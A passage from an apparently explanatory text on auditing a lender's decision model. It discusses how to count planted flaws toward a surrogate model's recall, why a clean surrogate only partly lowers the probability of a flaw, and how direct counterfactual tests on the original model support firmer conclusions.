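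The planted flaws also need checking before they count towards recall. Six of the 13 that Kane and colleagues screened were too weak to meet their thresholds, and a surrogate should not be penalised for missing a behaviour that the original barely shows. But dropping all the weak flaws leaves the ones that are easiest to find, so measured recall is higher than it would be in a real audit.

A surrogate with low recall misses many of the original's flaws, so finding no flaw in the surrogate doesn't rule one out in the original. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the lender's model has a certain flaw. The surrogate would show the flaw 60% of the time if the lender's model has it (a recall of 60%) and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Finding nothing in the surrogate lowers the chance only to 31%. With a recall of 95%, it would fall to 5%, but the auditor would need good evidence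 that recall is that high for this kind of flaw.

Testing the original model directly supports a firmer conclusion. Suppose an auditor changes the college listed for 300 randomly chosen applicants and none of the decisions change. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that changing the college would alter the decision for at most about 1% of applicants in the population sampled. This result doesn't depend on the surrogate's accuracy, but it applies only to the feature changed and the model tested.
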